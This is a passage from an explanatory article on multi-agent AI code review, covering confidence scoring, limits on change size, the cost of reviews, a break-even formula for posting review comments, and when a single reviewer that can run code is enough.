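| Limit the size of a change | Keep | Keep |

No experiment has tested praise between AI reviewers. The case for dropping it is that kind personalities made no significant difference to coding teams, though unkind ones harmed some teams' work.

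Softening criticism can hide information that an agent needs, because "This might be a problem" could express politeness or real doubt. A numerical confidence score is clearer. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, an earlier design, scores its confidence in each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. A team would still have to check how often such findings are right, because models can be badly overconfident.

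Rotating human reviewers relieves tired people and teaches them about unfamiliar code. Neither reason applies to a model, so the only remaining reason to switch models is that another may find different faults.

Limiting the size of a change helps both people and machines. When Paina and colleagues had agents check a whole repository at once, the agents found less than 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Dividing the files into small groups, each with its own session, raised that share roughly tenfold. The agents could still read the whole repository and also received a summary of the project and a map of which functions call which, so smaller assignments may not explain all of the gain. The pagination reviewer likewise needs one function to judge and the whole program to search for calls to it.

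The size limits in review tools don't show how large a change should be. Anthropic's deeper review normally refuses branches with more than 8,000 changed lines, and GitHub removed Copilot's 20,000-line limit in August 2026. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a large change with weak tests can take much more work to verify than to accept.

People who read the results also need less text. Copilot groups similar comments and leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews. For the pagination change, a person needs a summary with the fix, the test results and the question about empty lists, plus access to the full exchange. The summary should also state what nobody tested, because Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

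### Cost, and when a simpler review is enough

In Xiang and colleagues' experiment with programming-contest problems, each additional problem solved cost about $0.95 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts and $1.40 when Claude reviewed them. Reviews of real software cost more, and Anthropic says its standard service averages $15 to $25 per review.

Spending more usually finds more bugs, but it also gives people more reports to check. When Paina and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost of a full search rose from $8 to $131. The share of maintainer-fixed bugs it found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, while the share of its reports that matched one of those bugs stayed at about 7%. Cursor's *Bugbot Effort Levels* gives an average of 0.7 bugs per review at the default setting and 0.95 at the high one.

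Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would take the team 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment about it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth posting if it has more than a 15/70 chance, or about 21%, of being correct. A comment about a variable name that would save only 5 minutes breaks even only if it is certain to be right. So a reviewer can reasonably report a possible crash and leave out a style point that nobody disputes.

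A team can skip AI review if the author's drafts already pass more often than the break-even rate for the available reviewer, as Claude's did in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) also found no benefit from review by another company's model, which never changed whether the code for 12 GitHub issues passed hidden tests. That sample is too small to show much, because even if review changed one result in ten, it would have a 28% chance of changing none of the 12.

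One reviewer that can run code is enough when good tests exist and a mistake would be easy to undo. For example, a single agent that tried the pagination function with 101 items would have found the bug. The length of a change doesn't reliably show how much review it needs. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users.

A plain vote works for a question that has already been raised, such as whether the check covers every call to the function. It is less suitable for finding faults. Only one of the two reviewers noticed the lost page, which was the only real bug, and a rule that discarded findings without a second supporter, like the one in Cursor's first design, would have discarded it.

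The full procedure uses extra tokens, which would make it expensive to apply to every change. It makes most sense for code that handles payments, logins or deletion, and for disputes that remain after separate reviews. Qiu and Gill likewise suggest using their reviewer and critic only when the author is uncertain or the change affects high-risk code.
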